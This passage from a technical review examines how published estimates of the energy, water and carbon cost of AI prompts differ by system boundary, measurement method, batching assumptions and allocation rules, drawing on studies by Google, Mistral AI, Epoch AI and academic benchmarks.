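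For the narrow approach, the paper's table gives 0.02 grams of CO2e and 0.12 mL of water, but its text gives 0.01 grams and 0.15 mL. Bahi noted the mismatch without resolving it. At Google's emission factor, 0.10 Wh of electricity produces 0.009 grams of CO2e, which matches the text's rounded figure. The table lists 0.016 grams from electricity, which would require 0.17 Wh, so Google probably applied the full boundary at the efficient sites by mistake. The table's water figure looks right, since 0.10 Wh at Google's water usage rate gives 0.12 mL. These discrepancies don't affect the main results.

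### Networks and user devices

Google counts only equipment it operates, so Elsworth and colleagues leave out the internet connection to the user. They also leave out networking inside the data centre, because they estimate it to be negligible for a text prompt, but they count links between accelerators in the same computer. In a largely favourable review, *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton points out that Google published no upper limit for "negligible". The estimate is plausible for text, since a 300-word answer is only a couple of kilobytes, but a similar estimate for video would need better support.

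With the computing servers switched off, the networks, storage and cooling of the French supercomputer that trained BLOOM together drew 27 kW, or 13.5% of the 200 kW that the system drew during training. Luccioni and colleagues didn't separate the network's share, so the figure gives a loose upper limit on that share, and for a different setting.

Google and Mistral AI both leave out the electricity used by the user's phone or laptop. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* does too, on the grounds that it belongs in the user's own accounts. A laptop that draws 30 watts uses 0.5 Wh during a minute of reading, twice as much as Google reports for the prompt. But the laptop would probably have been on anyway, so leaving it out is reasonable for most questions about AI.

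Google's figure also excludes image and video generation, AI answers in Google Search, and the interface that developers pay to use, because it covers only text prompts in the Gemini apps. Mytton asks whether it includes the data centres that other companies run for Google, a question the paper doesn't address.

### Hardware, buildings and the BLOOM comparison

No per-task energy value in Bahi's database includes manufacturing, but some emissions figures do. Hardware accounts for up to 30% of a Gemini prompt's emissions (0.010 of 0.033 grams). Google's market-based emission factor raises that share by lowering the figure for electricity emissions.

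BLOOM's training run is the clearest example of how much the choice of boundary can change an estimate, though the model is now outdated. Luccioni and colleagues published totals of both 24.7 and 50.5 tonnes of CO2e for the same 118 days of training on 384 GPUs.

| Layer | Tonnes CO2e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for running the GPUs | 24.7 | 49% |
| Electricity for keeping the equipment switched on | 14.6 | 29% |
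| Manufacture of servers and GPUs | 11.2 | 22% |
| Total | 50.5 | 100% |

The model, machines and power grid are the same in both totals, so the doubling comes entirely from the boundary. Most papers on training would have reported the lower total, and *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, uses it to compare BLOOM with other models.

The exact ratio is less certain, because Luccioni and colleagues probably counted some idle electricity twice. The first row assumes that every GPU drew its rated 400 watts throughout, which already includes what the chip draws when idle. They then added idle electricity from separate measurements. The measured 200 kW over 118 days would be about 570 MWh, or 32 tonnes, compared with 39 tonnes for the first two rows together. Using 32 tonnes would make the full total about 44 tonnes, still nearly 1.8 times the lower figure.

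Luccioni and colleagues used substitute figures for the manufacturing row. They counted 2,500 kg of CO2e for each server, based on the data sheet of a similar product. For each GPU they used a lower-bound estimate of 150 kg, because Nvidia had published no figure. They spread both amounts over six years, assuming 85% use. They left out network switches and cooling equipment because they had no data for them.

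According to *An Exploratory Literature Study on Sharing and Energy Use of Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced BLOOM gives a third total of 81 tonnes, of which 14% is manufacture, 30% training and 55% idle consumption. Those percentages work out to about 11 tonnes for manufacture and 24 for training, the same as in the table, but 45 for idle consumption instead of 15. Two published accounts of the same run therefore differ by about 30 tonnes in the idle emissions they attribute to it.

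*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* extends the boundary to buildings in principle, and reports that Amazon spreads the emissions from constructing a data centre over 50 years, compared with six for the server racks. Disposal is also poorly covered, because the industry hardware data that the framework relies on stops before the end of the equipment's life and there are few estimates of what happens afterwards.

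### Training and discarded experiments

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* treats a trained model as a capital good, a large investment that produces output for years, like a factory machine. LCA practitioners include capital goods unless they can show that the contribution is negligible. Under that rule, training belongs inside the boundary, because it makes up between 32% and 56% of the footprint for a hypothetical company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. The exact share depends on how many tokens the model processes in its lifetime, which no leading developer discloses.

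Sources disagree about the relative size of training and inference. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that inference may take more than 90% of a language model's lifetime computing. Luccioni and colleagues cite a report by Meta in which inference caused only about a third of the company's machine-learning emissions, with training, data management and storage making up the rest. That report dates from 2021, before chatbots had mass audiences, so the higher inference share is more believable for a popular model today, though not necessarily for one that few people use.

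An estimate that includes training must also define which runs count. Developers try smaller models, search for good settings and abandon failed runs before they train the model they release. BLOOM's final run caused 24.7 of the 66.3 tonnes of emissions from the electricity used for the project's computing, or 37%. A trial model with 104 billion parameters caused another 15 tonnes. An Epoch AI analysis of company filings, cited in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, found that final training runs also take a minority of research and development computing at commercial laboratories. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) leaves preliminary runs out of its estimates but acknowledges that they can account for at least half the total.

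Attributing all the experiments' energy and water use to the final model isn't obviously right either. The BLOOM project released several of its smaller models, and people used them, so the analyst has to decide how to allocate the total among several models.

### Mistral AI's life-cycle assessment

Mistral AI drew the widest boundary of any developer with a published per-answer figure. Its study counts server manufacture as well as the electricity for GPUs, host processors and cooling, and covers greenhouse gases, water and mineral depletion. It follows the ISO standards, the GHG Protocol's product standard and a French method for "frugal AI". Mistral carried out the study with Carbone 4, a French climate consultancy, and ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it, and Carbone 4 describes their work as an independent audit.

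Mistral AI reports training and use separately:

- Training the model Mistral Large 2 caused 20,400 tonnes of CO2e. Mistral AI dates this total to January 2025, "after 18 months of usage", which leaves it unclear whether some of the model's use is in there too.
- A 400-token answer from Le Chat, its assistant, causes 1.14 grams, excluding the user's device.

Mistral AI calls the second result "marginal", apparently meaning only that it excludes training. The result still includes part of the servers' manufacture, which one more answer doesn't change.

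Dividing one result by the other shows that training caused as much CO2e as about 18 billion answers of that length. Including training would therefore double the footprint of each answer if the model writes 18 billion of them in its lifetime, and more than double it if the model writes fewer. Readers can't calculate the actual increase because Mistral AI hasn't published the number of answers. It recommends that companies track the ratio of inference to total life-cycle impacts, but suggests that disclosing the ratio should be optional, and it hasn't disclosed its own.

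Mistral AI also doesn't publish the energy per answer, which would make its study comparable with most others. If all 1.14 grams of CO2e per answer came from electricity, an answer could use about 3 Wh on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 20 Wh on the low-carbon French grid of the BLOOM study. But the impact of making GPUs can't safely be ignored, because Mistral AI describes it as a significant part of the total. The company had to approximate that impact because no reliable inventory was available.

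Google's and Mistral AI's emissions figures for a single answer have similar boundaries. Both include host machines, cooling and hardware manufacture, and both exclude training and user devices. Differences in boundary therefore explain little of the nearly 40-fold gap between the figures.

### How much of the spread comes from the boundary

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* says that boundary choices alone can change a published figure by an order of magnitude, and Elsworth and colleagues make a similar claim. The effect appears smaller for a well-run service in their own numbers. The table below starts with the accelerators in a Gemini prompt and adds one group of layers at a time. The last row uses the 32–56% training share from the hypothetical company, so it is only a rough guide to Google.

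| Boundary | Grams CO2e per prompt | Relative to accelerators alone |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.013 | 1 |
| Plus host, idle capacity and overhead | 0.023 | 1.7 |
| Plus hardware manufacture | 0.033 | 2.5 |
| Plus training | 0.049 to 0.075 | 3.7 to 5.7 |

The effect is even smaller for energy alone. When Bahi harmonised the published estimates to a boundary of servers plus cooling and power conversion, 110 of the 132 needed no change. Omitting the adjustment changed each of the seven reference values Bahi tested by at most 12%. A hundredfold spread in the energy of a short answer must therefore come mostly from differences in the models, the workloads and the assumptions about how busy the chips are. The boundary can matter far more for a little-used service, as BLOOM's idle cloud machine showed, or for a model whose training energy is spread over few users.

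### Narrow or wide

The choice of boundary depends on what the figure is for. Counting only the accelerators makes sense when comparing the efficiency of two models. If both run on the same chips under the same conditions, any difference comes from the models, and there is no need to estimate emissions from chip manufacturing. AI Energy Score takes this approach, running every model on the same type of GPU, one request at a time. This makes the test less realistic, since commercial services batch their requests.

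Google justifies its intermediate boundary by arguing that a company should measure what its engineers can change. This is a reason to exclude the internet connection and the user's phone, but not training, which Google controls completely and leaves to future work. Under ISO 14044, the decision to exclude something depends instead on whether the omission would change the conclusions.

Supporters of a wide boundary want to count the whole environmental burden. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) follows AI from raw materials to electronic waste, and recommends that governments require standardised life-cycle assessments before a company releases a model or deploys it widely. This is a demanding requirement while data on GPU manufacture remain so poor. A wide total can also mix good measurements with bad guesses, and readers cannot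 tell them apart unless the analyst lists the layers separately.

The best reason for a wide boundary is that a narrow one can reward a company for moving resource use outside the boundary instead of reducing it. For example, a developer can use a large model to generate training examples for a small one, a technique called distillation. The small model then uses less energy per answer, but a figure for inference alone leaves out the energy used to generate the examples. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* would attribute that energy to the small model, but would still attribute the energy used to train the large model to the large model.

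Energy figures also leave out the emissions from manufacturing new hardware. Suppose Google replaced its chips twice as often, which cut the electricity per prompt by 20% but doubled the emissions from hardware. Total emissions per prompt would rise from 0.033 to 0.038 grams, because the extra manufacturing emissions would outweigh the reduction from using less electricity. If each kilowatt-hour caused four times the emissions, the same replacement would lower the total from 0.102 to 0.094 grams.

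## Obtaining the energy figure: models, laboratory benchmarks and fleet meters

Only the company that runs a chatbot can meter the machines behind it, as Google did for Gemini. Outsiders have to estimate the energy used per request. They can divide the service's total electricity by its number of requests, calculate the energy from the number of computations an answer requires, or infer it from how fast the answer arrives. They can also run open models, which anyone can download, on their own machines, measure the energy used, and assume that commercial services behave similarly.

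### Dividing a service's electricity by its requests

De Vries began with ChatGPT as a whole. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, had estimated in February 2023 that the service needed 3,617 servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each, and that it answered 195 million requests a day. De Vries assumed that every server drew 6.5 kW, its maximum, around the clock:

- *daily electricity = 3,617 servers × 6.5 kW × 24 hours ≈ 564,000 kWh*
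- *energy per request = 564,000 kWh ÷ 195 million requests ≈ 2.9 Wh*

De Vries described this as "at most" 2.9 Wh, but most people repeat it as "around 3 Wh", which no longer sounds like an upper limit.

De Vries also reached 3 Wh by a simpler calculation, multiplying Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search by ten. The multiplier came from the chairman of Google's parent company, who said in 2023 that an exchange with a language model would probably cost ten times as much as a search. The agreement between the two calculations adds little support for the estimate, because the chairman was talking about money and the search figure was 14 years old.

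Assuming maximum power makes the result too high. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu et al., 2025) compared measured GPU energy with estimates based on rated power and found that the estimates were nearly always too high, by a factor of 4.1 in the worst case. De Vries also left out cooling, which lowers the result, but by much less.

The number of servers is a bigger problem, because SemiAnalysis didn't have a count. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis calculated how many servers ChatGPT would need if the model had 175 billion parameters and each request involved 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. That output is about 1,500 words, far longer than most chatbot answers. If the answer were 500 tokens and the servers drew 70% of their maximum power, the estimate would fall from 2.9 Wh to about 0.5 Wh, assuming energy is proportional to output.

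Dividing a service's total electricity use by its number of requests is a sound way to calculate mean energy per request, because the total includes idle machines, retries and unusually long answers. Anyone could do this if a company published both figures. De Vries had neither, so the calculation was a bottom-up estimate scaled up to the whole service and then divided back into a per-request figure.

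### From arithmetic to watt-hours

In Epoch AI's estimate, Josh You started from the computing work in one GPT-4o answer:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 2 × 100 billion parameters | 200 billion |
| Operations per answer | × 500 tokens | 100 trillion |
| Time on one H100 at full speed | ÷ 989 trillion per second | 0.1 seconds |
| Time at 10% utilisation | ÷ 0.1 | 1 second |
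| Power per GPU, with its share of server and building | 1,500 W × 70% | 1,050 W |
| Energy per answer | 1,050 W × 1 second ÷ 3,600 | 0.3 Wh |

The one second is chip time. Because of batching, the user waits longer than that.

The 10% utilization figure matters as much as the parameter count, and You's price check supports it. Companies that host Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, charged about $3.50 per million output tokens. Renting the H100s to produce those tokens would have cost about 22 cents if the chips had run at full speed. Hosts compete on price and probably earn thin margins, so most of the difference must come from chips running well below full speed.

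The price check can be compared with the table by absolute speed but not directly by percentage of peak, because it uses the chip's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice the 16-bit peak in the table. At $2 an hour, $3.50 pays for 1.75 hours on an H100. To produce a million tokens in that time, the chip would have to perform about 130 trillion operations per second. The 0.3 Wh estimate is based on 99 trillion, which therefore looks slightly cautious, unless the hosts were selling at a loss.

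The parameter count is a guess, since OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size. Josh You deliberately chose high values for most inputs, and calculated that other plausible combinations would give from 0.1 to 4 Wh. Long inputs raise the figure, to about 2.5 Wh for 10,000 tokens, because the model relates every input token to every other, and that work grows with the square of the input's length.

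Even knowing a model's parameter count would leave a lot of uncertainty about its energy use. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, metered 86 open models on seven benchmarks. The rank correlation between active parameters and energy was only 0.28 to 0.52, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. Energy correlated more strongly with the number of tokens generated, at 0.70 to 0.79, but two Gemma models that generated nearly the same number of tokens still differed 23-fold in energy.

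### Batching and utilisation

To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. With only one request, fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic, so most of the chip's arithmetic units are idle. With a batch of 32 requests, the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it for 32 tokens, one per request. Each round takes longer than it would for a single request, but far less than 32 times as long, and the power rises only moderately.

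The example below is for a 300-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The first column is close to what Yang and Armour measured for one request at a time. The second column is hypothetical, with each user's answer arriving at half the speed and the chips drawing 50% more power.

| | Batch size 1 | Batch size 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each answer | 100 tokens per second | 50 tokens per second |
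| Total output | 100 tokens per second | 1,600 tokens per second |
| Power of the eight GPUs | 3.2 kW | 4.8 kW |
| Time to write the answer | 3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Energy for the whole batch | 2.7 Wh | 8 Wh |
| Energy per answer | 2.7 Wh | 0.25 Wh |

The user waits twice as long, but the answer takes about a tenth of the energy. In practice, requests start and finish at different times, so modern servers use continuous batching, which replaces each finished request with a new one.

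Yang and Armour tested how the number of requests served at once affects energy use in seven model configurations, keeping the machine and the lengths of prompts and answers constant. Serving one request at a time used, on average, 6.6 times as much energy per token as keeping the machine full, with a range of 2.9 to 18.5. It reduced output by a factor of 11 but power by a factor of only 1.5.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five, though the savings eventually level off. One coding model approached that limit at about 512 simultaneous requests, while the much larger DeepSeek R1 was still becoming more efficient when its eight chips ran out of memory.

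Memory often limits how many requests a server can handle at once, because the server has to store intermediate results for each one, and these grow with the text. Long answers therefore use more energy both because they contain more tokens and because each token takes more energy. On a single B200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, Chung and colleagues could serve 512 chats at once with the open model Qwen 3 32B, but only 128 reasoning problems. The reasoning answers were 11 times as long and took 2.1 times as much energy per token, so each used 0.61 Wh, 23 times the 0.026 Wh of a chat answer.

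"Utilisation" can mean the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic rate that it achieves, the share of its maximum power that it draws, or the share of the day in which a machine has requests to serve. In Epoch AI's estimate, the first is 10% and the second is 70%, which is possible because moving data also uses power. An analyst who applies one study's percentage to a different quantity can easily be wrong by a factor of several.

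### Inferring energy from response speed

Anyone can time a commercial model's answers, even if its size is secret. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, used such timings to estimate the energy of 30 models. They took the speeds from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI services, and calculated:

*energy per query = (output tokens ÷ tokens per second + delay before the first token) × power assigned to one request × PUE*

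Jegham and colleagues based their power figure for GPT-4o and other large models on assumptions. They assumed that eight requests share a server with eight H100 or H200 chips and a maximum power of 10.2 kW, that the GPUs draw 45–60% of their maximum, and that the rest of the server draws 50% of its maximum. That comes to about 0.7 kW per request with cooling, so their estimate of 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o answer corresponds to roughly two seconds at that power.

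Their results for models of early 2025, all now superseded, include several reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering:

| Model | 100 tokens in, 300 out | 1,000 in, 1,000 out | 10,000 in, 1,500 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.10 Wh | 0.27 Wh | 0.45 Wh |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 Wh | 1.2 Wh | 1.8 Wh |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.84 Wh | 2.8 Wh | 5.5 Wh |
| The same, with extended thinking | 3.5 Wh | 5.7 Wh | 17 Wh |
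| o3 (reasoning) | 7.0 Wh | 21 Wh | 39 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 24 Wh | 29 Wh | 34 Wh |

DeepSeek-R1's energy hardly depends on the length of the answer, presumably because the model spends most of the time on its reasoning.

Jegham and colleagues chose a batch size of 8 because most models begin to answer within a second, and earlier studies had found that speed to be consistent with batches of 4 to 16. A batch of 4 would raise the GPT-4o estimate to about 0.76 Wh, and a batch of 16 would lower it to 0.24 Wh. They didn't test larger batches, although Chung and colleagues found that a single newer chip can serve hundreds of chats at once.

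A more basic flaw is that the method can get the direction of the effect wrong. A larger batch slows each answer but reduces the energy per token. Because Jegham and colleagues fix the batch size, their method always treats a slow answer as energy-intensive, so a provider that runs large batches would look wasteful.

GPT-4o mini was slower than GPT-4o despite being smaller, so Jegham and colleagues concluded that OpenAI ran it on older A100 chips. They gave both models the same energy estimate, 0.42 Wh. But the slowness may have come from large batches instead. Epoch AI points out that providers can serve a model more cheaply by generating its tokens more slowly, and timings alone cannot distinguish large batches from old chips.

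The two methods also give conflicting results for DeepSeek-V3. Jegham and colleagues estimated that a short answer uses 3.5 Wh, eight times as much as one from GPT-4o. Epoch AI thought DeepSeek-V3 would probably use less energy per token than GPT-4o, because it has only 37 billion active parameters. Less efficient data centres could explain some of the gap, but the PUE values that Jegham and colleagues assumed, 1.27 and 1.12, differ by only 13%. The rest of the gap arises because they treat slow answers as energy-intensive.

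### Modelling a fully loaded server

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy Use of AI Inference*, avoided having to guess the batch size. They first released the work as a preprint, and *Joule* published a revised version in 2026 as *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*. Instead of one user's speed, they used the total output of a busy server:

*energy per query = PUE × server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second from the whole server*

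The output rates come mainly from Nvidia's published benchmarks of open models, which ran on eight H100s, or ten for DeepSeek-R1, with many simultaneous requests. For Llama 3.1 405B on a server that draws 70% of its 10.2 kW maximum, with a PUE of 1.2, one benchmark's rate of 3,662 tokens per second gives 0.20 Wh for a 300-token answer. Another benchmark with the same model, number of chips and text lengths has a rate of 2,050 tokens per second, which gives 0.35 Wh. Even good public data therefore leave the estimate uncertain by nearly a factor of two.

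To reflect such variation, Oviedo and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE. Their main result pools three models with more than 200 billion parameters. The ranges in brackets are interquartile ranges, which contain the middle half of the simulated results.

| | Median answer of 300 tokens | Median answer of 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Three large models, journal version | 0.31 Wh (0.16–0.60) | 3.91 Wh (2.15–7.05) |
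| Three large models, preprint | 0.34 Wh (0.18–0.67) | 4.32 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone, journal version | 0.63 Wh | 10.6 Wh (4.29–21.7) |

The 5,000-token case represents reasoning models and long agentic work. Energy rises 13-fold while output rises almost 17-fold, because the benchmarks tend to show a higher output rate for longer answers. No benchmark went much beyond 4,000 output tokens, so Oviedo and colleagues held the output rate constant beyond that length and acknowledge that this probably underestimates the energy used by very long answers. Yang and Armour's results support this. When they let four models write up to 128,000 tokens, the last tokens took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those in the first 8,000.

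Measurements of the same models support the estimates. ML.ENERGY, a benchmark described below, measured 0.21 Wh of GPU energy per Llama 3.1 405B answer. Multiplying this by 1.72, the ratio of Google's full energy figure to the figure for its accelerators alone, gives 0.36 Wh, close to the 0.39 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues estimated. They also cite the agreement with Altman's 0.34 Wh and Google's 0.24 Wh, but that is weaker evidence because neither OpenAI nor Google disclosed the length of its answers. Google's figure also includes idle machines, which Oviedo and colleagues leave out of their per-query figure. They add 31% for idle machines, networking and uneven demand only when they estimate the energy use of a whole fleet.

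They conclude that estimates based on non-production conditions overstate energy per query by a factor of 4 to 20. A handful of comparisons produce this range:

- The International Energy Agency's estimates were about 20 times theirs for the model Mixtral 8x22B (1.25 Wh against 0.06 Wh) and about 4 times theirs for DeepSeek-R1 (2.25 Wh against 0.63 Wh).
- A laboratory measurement of Llama 3.1 70B was about 11 times their estimate (1.01 Wh against 0.09 Wh).

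These figures came from tests or assumptions without batching or efficient serving software. The factor doesn't apply to every high estimate, and dividing a measurement from a busy commercial service by it would be a mistake.

Oviedo and colleagues also attribute de Vries's 2.9 Wh to a lack of batching, which is hard to reconcile with the implied throughput. If 3,617 servers generated 2,000 tokens for each of 195 million daily requests, each server averaged about 1,250 tokens per second. In Yang and Armour's tests, eight newer H100s serving one request at a time generated only 71 to 190 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis must therefore have assumed substantial batching, and the long answers, older chips and maximum power better explain the high figure.

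### Two benchmarks of the same model

AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY both publish measurements of open models, but under nearly opposite conditions. Whereas AI Energy Score tests one request at a time, ML.ENERGY, which researchers at the University of Michigan run, keeps the server as full as its settings allow. Chung and colleagues submit a large set of requests at once, wait until the batch reaches its maximum size, and use only the energy from that steady period:

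*energy per answer = (energy in the steady period ÷ tokens generated in it) × average tokens per answer*

They discard the start and end of the run, when the batch is smaller and each token takes more energy.

In August 2025, Elsworth and colleagues pointed out that two such approaches gave sixfold different estimates of the energy per query of Llama 3.1 70B. The gap now looks much larger. Oviedo and colleagues collected figures of 1.72 Wh from AI Energy Score and 0.04 Wh from the latest version of ML.ENERGY, a difference of about 43 times. Batching may not explain all of it, because the benchmarks also use different software, and one figure is a mean and the other a median. Yang and Armour's 6.6-fold average is a better estimate of batching's effect, since they changed little else.

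ML.ENERGY's test conditions are closer to those of a popular chatbot, but its server always has requests waiting, whereas real services have quiet hours. AI Energy Score's conditions are closer to those of a private server that a company installs for a few employees. Both benchmarks report only GPU energy. The AI Energy Score leaderboard labels its results as GPU energy, which supports Google's description of what that benchmark measures over the wider boundary given in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*.

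Batching helps some models more than others, so testing one request at a time doesn't compare them fairly, though it is often defended as unrealistic but fair because every model faces the same conditions. Chung and colleagues compared two small Microsoft models, Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Small. Small has nearly twice as many parameters, but it stores its intermediate results in a third of the memory, so it can serve larger batches and uses less energy per answer.

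The effect of reduced numerical precision on energy use can also reverse at small batch sizes. Storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 usually saves energy on a busy server. Yang and Armour measured a saving of about a quarter, with almost no change in test scores. But at batch sizes of 8 to 16, Chung and colleagues found that the 8-bit versions used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%. A benchmark without batching could lead a company to reject a change that would cut its electricity use.

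ML.ENERGY released version 3.0 of its benchmark in February 2026. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026) lists a reasoning task, tests on B200 chips and new models such as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's open GPT OSS. On B200s, DeepSeek R1 answers averaged about 11,300 tokens and 7.45 Wh of GPU energy. In March, the newsletter announced a toolkit for downloading and analysing the data. The AI Energy Score leaderboard mixes tests from February and December 2025, so readers should check the date beside each model.

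### Why the date matters

Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in twelve months, to 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The median prompt must therefore have used about 8 Wh a year earlier, more than de Vries's estimate for ChatGPT. An energy figure without a date is almost useless if a service's energy use can change that much in a year.

Google attributes most of the 33-fold fall to changes in its models. This is plausible because hardware and serving improvements alone are unlikely to explain a fall that large. In Chung and colleagues' tests of language models, moving from an H100 to a B200 at equal response speeds cut energy use by a median of 35%, though some combinations used up to 53% more energy on the B200. Lower precision saves perhaps another quarter. Better batching can save more, but only if the servers were poorly filled before.

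The comparison shows that the Gemini app's typical prompt now takes much less energy, which is useful for judging the app. But Google replaced the models in between, so it doesn't show that any one model became 33 times as efficient. The answers may also have changed in length and quality. A fair test of efficiency would give both years' systems the same prompts and require answers of the same quality.

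Google's unusual median makes this problem worse, because the median can drop sharply when a lighter model starts serving the 50th-percentile prompt. Google hasn't disclosed its mix of models, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 33-fold fall came from such a switch.

Open models allow a cleaner comparison. Yang and Armour ran models released between July 2024 and August 2026 with the same serving software, on the same machines within each size class. They found no clear trend in energy per benchmark point by release date. Newer models scored higher, but many also used more energy. The best models in the three size classes improved on the oldest by factors of 5 to 32 on this measure. The sample has too few releases from before mid-2025 to establish a long-run rate of improvement.

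These results are compatible with Google's. The average new model isn't much more efficient, but a company that can pick the best one and send most of its traffic to it can greatly reduce its energy per prompt. Because the saving depends on that choice, we can't assume that Google's rate of decline will hold across the industry, or at Google next year.

Oviedo and colleagues expect further efficiency gains. They estimate that the median energy per query would fall from 0.31 Wh to 0.16 Wh with better hardware and data centres alone, to 0.11 Wh with better serving alone, and to 0.08 Wh with better models alone. Combining all three could cut energy per query 8- to 20-fold. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, cautions that these gains depend on operators deploying the improvements and maintaining answer quality.

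A service can become more efficient per token and still use more energy per answer if its answers get longer. In 44 comparisons of the same open model with reasoning off and on, Yang and Armour found that reasoning, which lengthens answers, multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. It raised test scores by a median of 4.5 points out of 100, but scores fell in eight cases, often because the model hit the length limit before finishing.

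### What each method can establish

| Method | Can establish | Cannot establish | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a total (de Vries) | a service's mean, if both totals are real | much at all when the total comes from a model | founder of Digiconomist, a company that studies harmful side effects of digital trends |
| Counting operations (Epoch AI) | the order of magnitude, and which assumptions matter | the energy of a model whose size is secret | research group that tracks AI trends |
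| Timing answers (Jegham and colleagues) | how long users wait | energy, unless the chips and batch size are known | university researchers who propose their method as a basis for regulation |
| Modelling a full server (Oviedo and colleagues) | what an efficient, busy service could achieve | what a particular company does achieve | eight Microsoft employees |
| Benchmarking (ML.ENERGY, AI Energy Score) | the measured energy of an open model under stated conditions | the energy of closed models or uneven traffic | university researchers; Hugging Face and Salesforce |
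| Metering a fleet (Elsworth and colleagues) | the energy of a real service | anything about other companies' services | Google |

Several of these authors have an interest in the answer. Microsoft and Google sell AI services and benefit if the public thinks those services are efficient, while Digiconomist's purpose is to expose problems. De Vries declared no competing interests, and Oviedo and colleagues name their employer and use only public data. An interest can influence choices that look technical, such as reporting a median instead of a mean or assuming maximum power, though it doesn't in itself make a calculation wrong.

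These choices are easy to find in de Vries's and Oviedo's work, because readers can replace an input and redo the calculation. Readers can't do this with Google's estimate, because the company publishes neither the token counts nor the model mix. Google has the best data of anyone in the table, and its figure would be the most valuable to check, but outsiders have to take it on trust.

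## Dividing shared burdens among queries

Many of the burdens of answering a query are shared with other queries. A server reads the same model parameters for dozens of users at once, spare machines are kept ready for traffic peaks, and one training run serves every query the model ever receives. Analysts who agree on the unit of work, the boundary and the total energy can still publish different per-query figures if they use different rules to allocate these shared burdens.

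ISO 14044 sets an order of preference:

1. Avoid allocation, either by subdividing the process or by expanding the system.
2. If that is impossible, divide the burden by a physical relation.
3. If no physical relation will do, use another one, such as price.

Subdividing usually means more detailed metering. If a company trains and serves models in the same building, it can meter the two groups of machines separately, so that only the burden of cooling and other common equipment still has to be divided.

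Expanding the system means counting a by-product and subtracting the burden of whatever it replaces. Suppose a data centre's electricity causes 3,000 tonnes of CO2e a year, and the operator sells 4 million kWh of waste heat to nearby homes. If the heat replaces gas boilers that emit 200 grams per kWh, the analyst subtracts 800 tonnes and assigns 2,200 to computing. If it replaces heat pumps that emit 100 grams, the analyst assigns 2,600 to computing. ISO acknowledges in its 2020 amendment to the standard that different expansions can give significantly different results.

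Under the same amendment, the second step applies only if the operator can vary the outputs independently and the burden changes as a result. Serving qualifies because a chatbot can write more long answers without writing more short ones, and an engineer can measure how the electricity use changes. Training does not, because a finished run used the same energy whether the model goes on to answer a billion queries or a hundred billion. Dividing training energy by queries or tokens therefore belongs to the third step, although it looks physical because both are counts.

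Price is the usual basis for dividing shared burdens among services. A company that sells a chatbot, an image generator and file storage in one subscription might divide the shared electricity in proportion to the revenue it credits to each.

ISO acknowledges that allocation methods "reflect value choices, intentionally or unintentionally". De Saxcé (2015), in *Avoiding "system expansion"?*, rejects allocation between jointly produced products as "inherently normative".

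### Idle capacity

Elsworth and colleagues assign the energy used by idle machines to the model those machines are kept ready to run, then divide it equally among that model's prompts. A one-line question is therefore assigned as much idle energy as a long document sent to the same model. This equal split matters little for Gemini, where idle machines account for a tenth of the total energy, but other ways of dividing energy can give very different results when a model receives a mix of short and long prompts.

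Suppose a service spends 100 kWh a day on idle machines. It handles 900,000 chat prompts, mostly in the daytime, and 100,000 agent prompts, mostly at night. The agent prompts account for 70% of the tokens and 60% of the machine-hours, but only 20% of demand in the busiest hour.

| Idle energy divided by | Share charged to chat | Per chat prompt | Per agent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 90% | 0.10 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
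| Tokens | 30% | 0.03 Wh | 0.70 Wh |
| Machine-hours | 40% | 0.04 Wh | 0.60 Wh |
| Demand at the peak | 80% | 0.09 Wh | 0.20 Wh |

The last rule has the best causal argument, at least for machines the operator keeps for peak demand. Google uses a similar rule internally. *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (Schneider and Mattia, 2024) assigns the idle power of shared machines to the teams that reserve capacity, and the power above idle to the teams using the machines.

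In Google's example, a cluster draws 6 MW when idle. One team holds all the reservations, and another runs low-priority jobs in whatever capacity is left. At night the cluster draws 12 MW and the two teams use it equally, so the first team is responsible for 9 MW and the second for 3 MW. Dividing everything by use would give each of them 6 MW. Google's rule rewards flexible work, which is reasonable as long as the machines would be on anyway. If the company started buying machines for the low-priority jobs, the rule would assign those jobs too little of the power.

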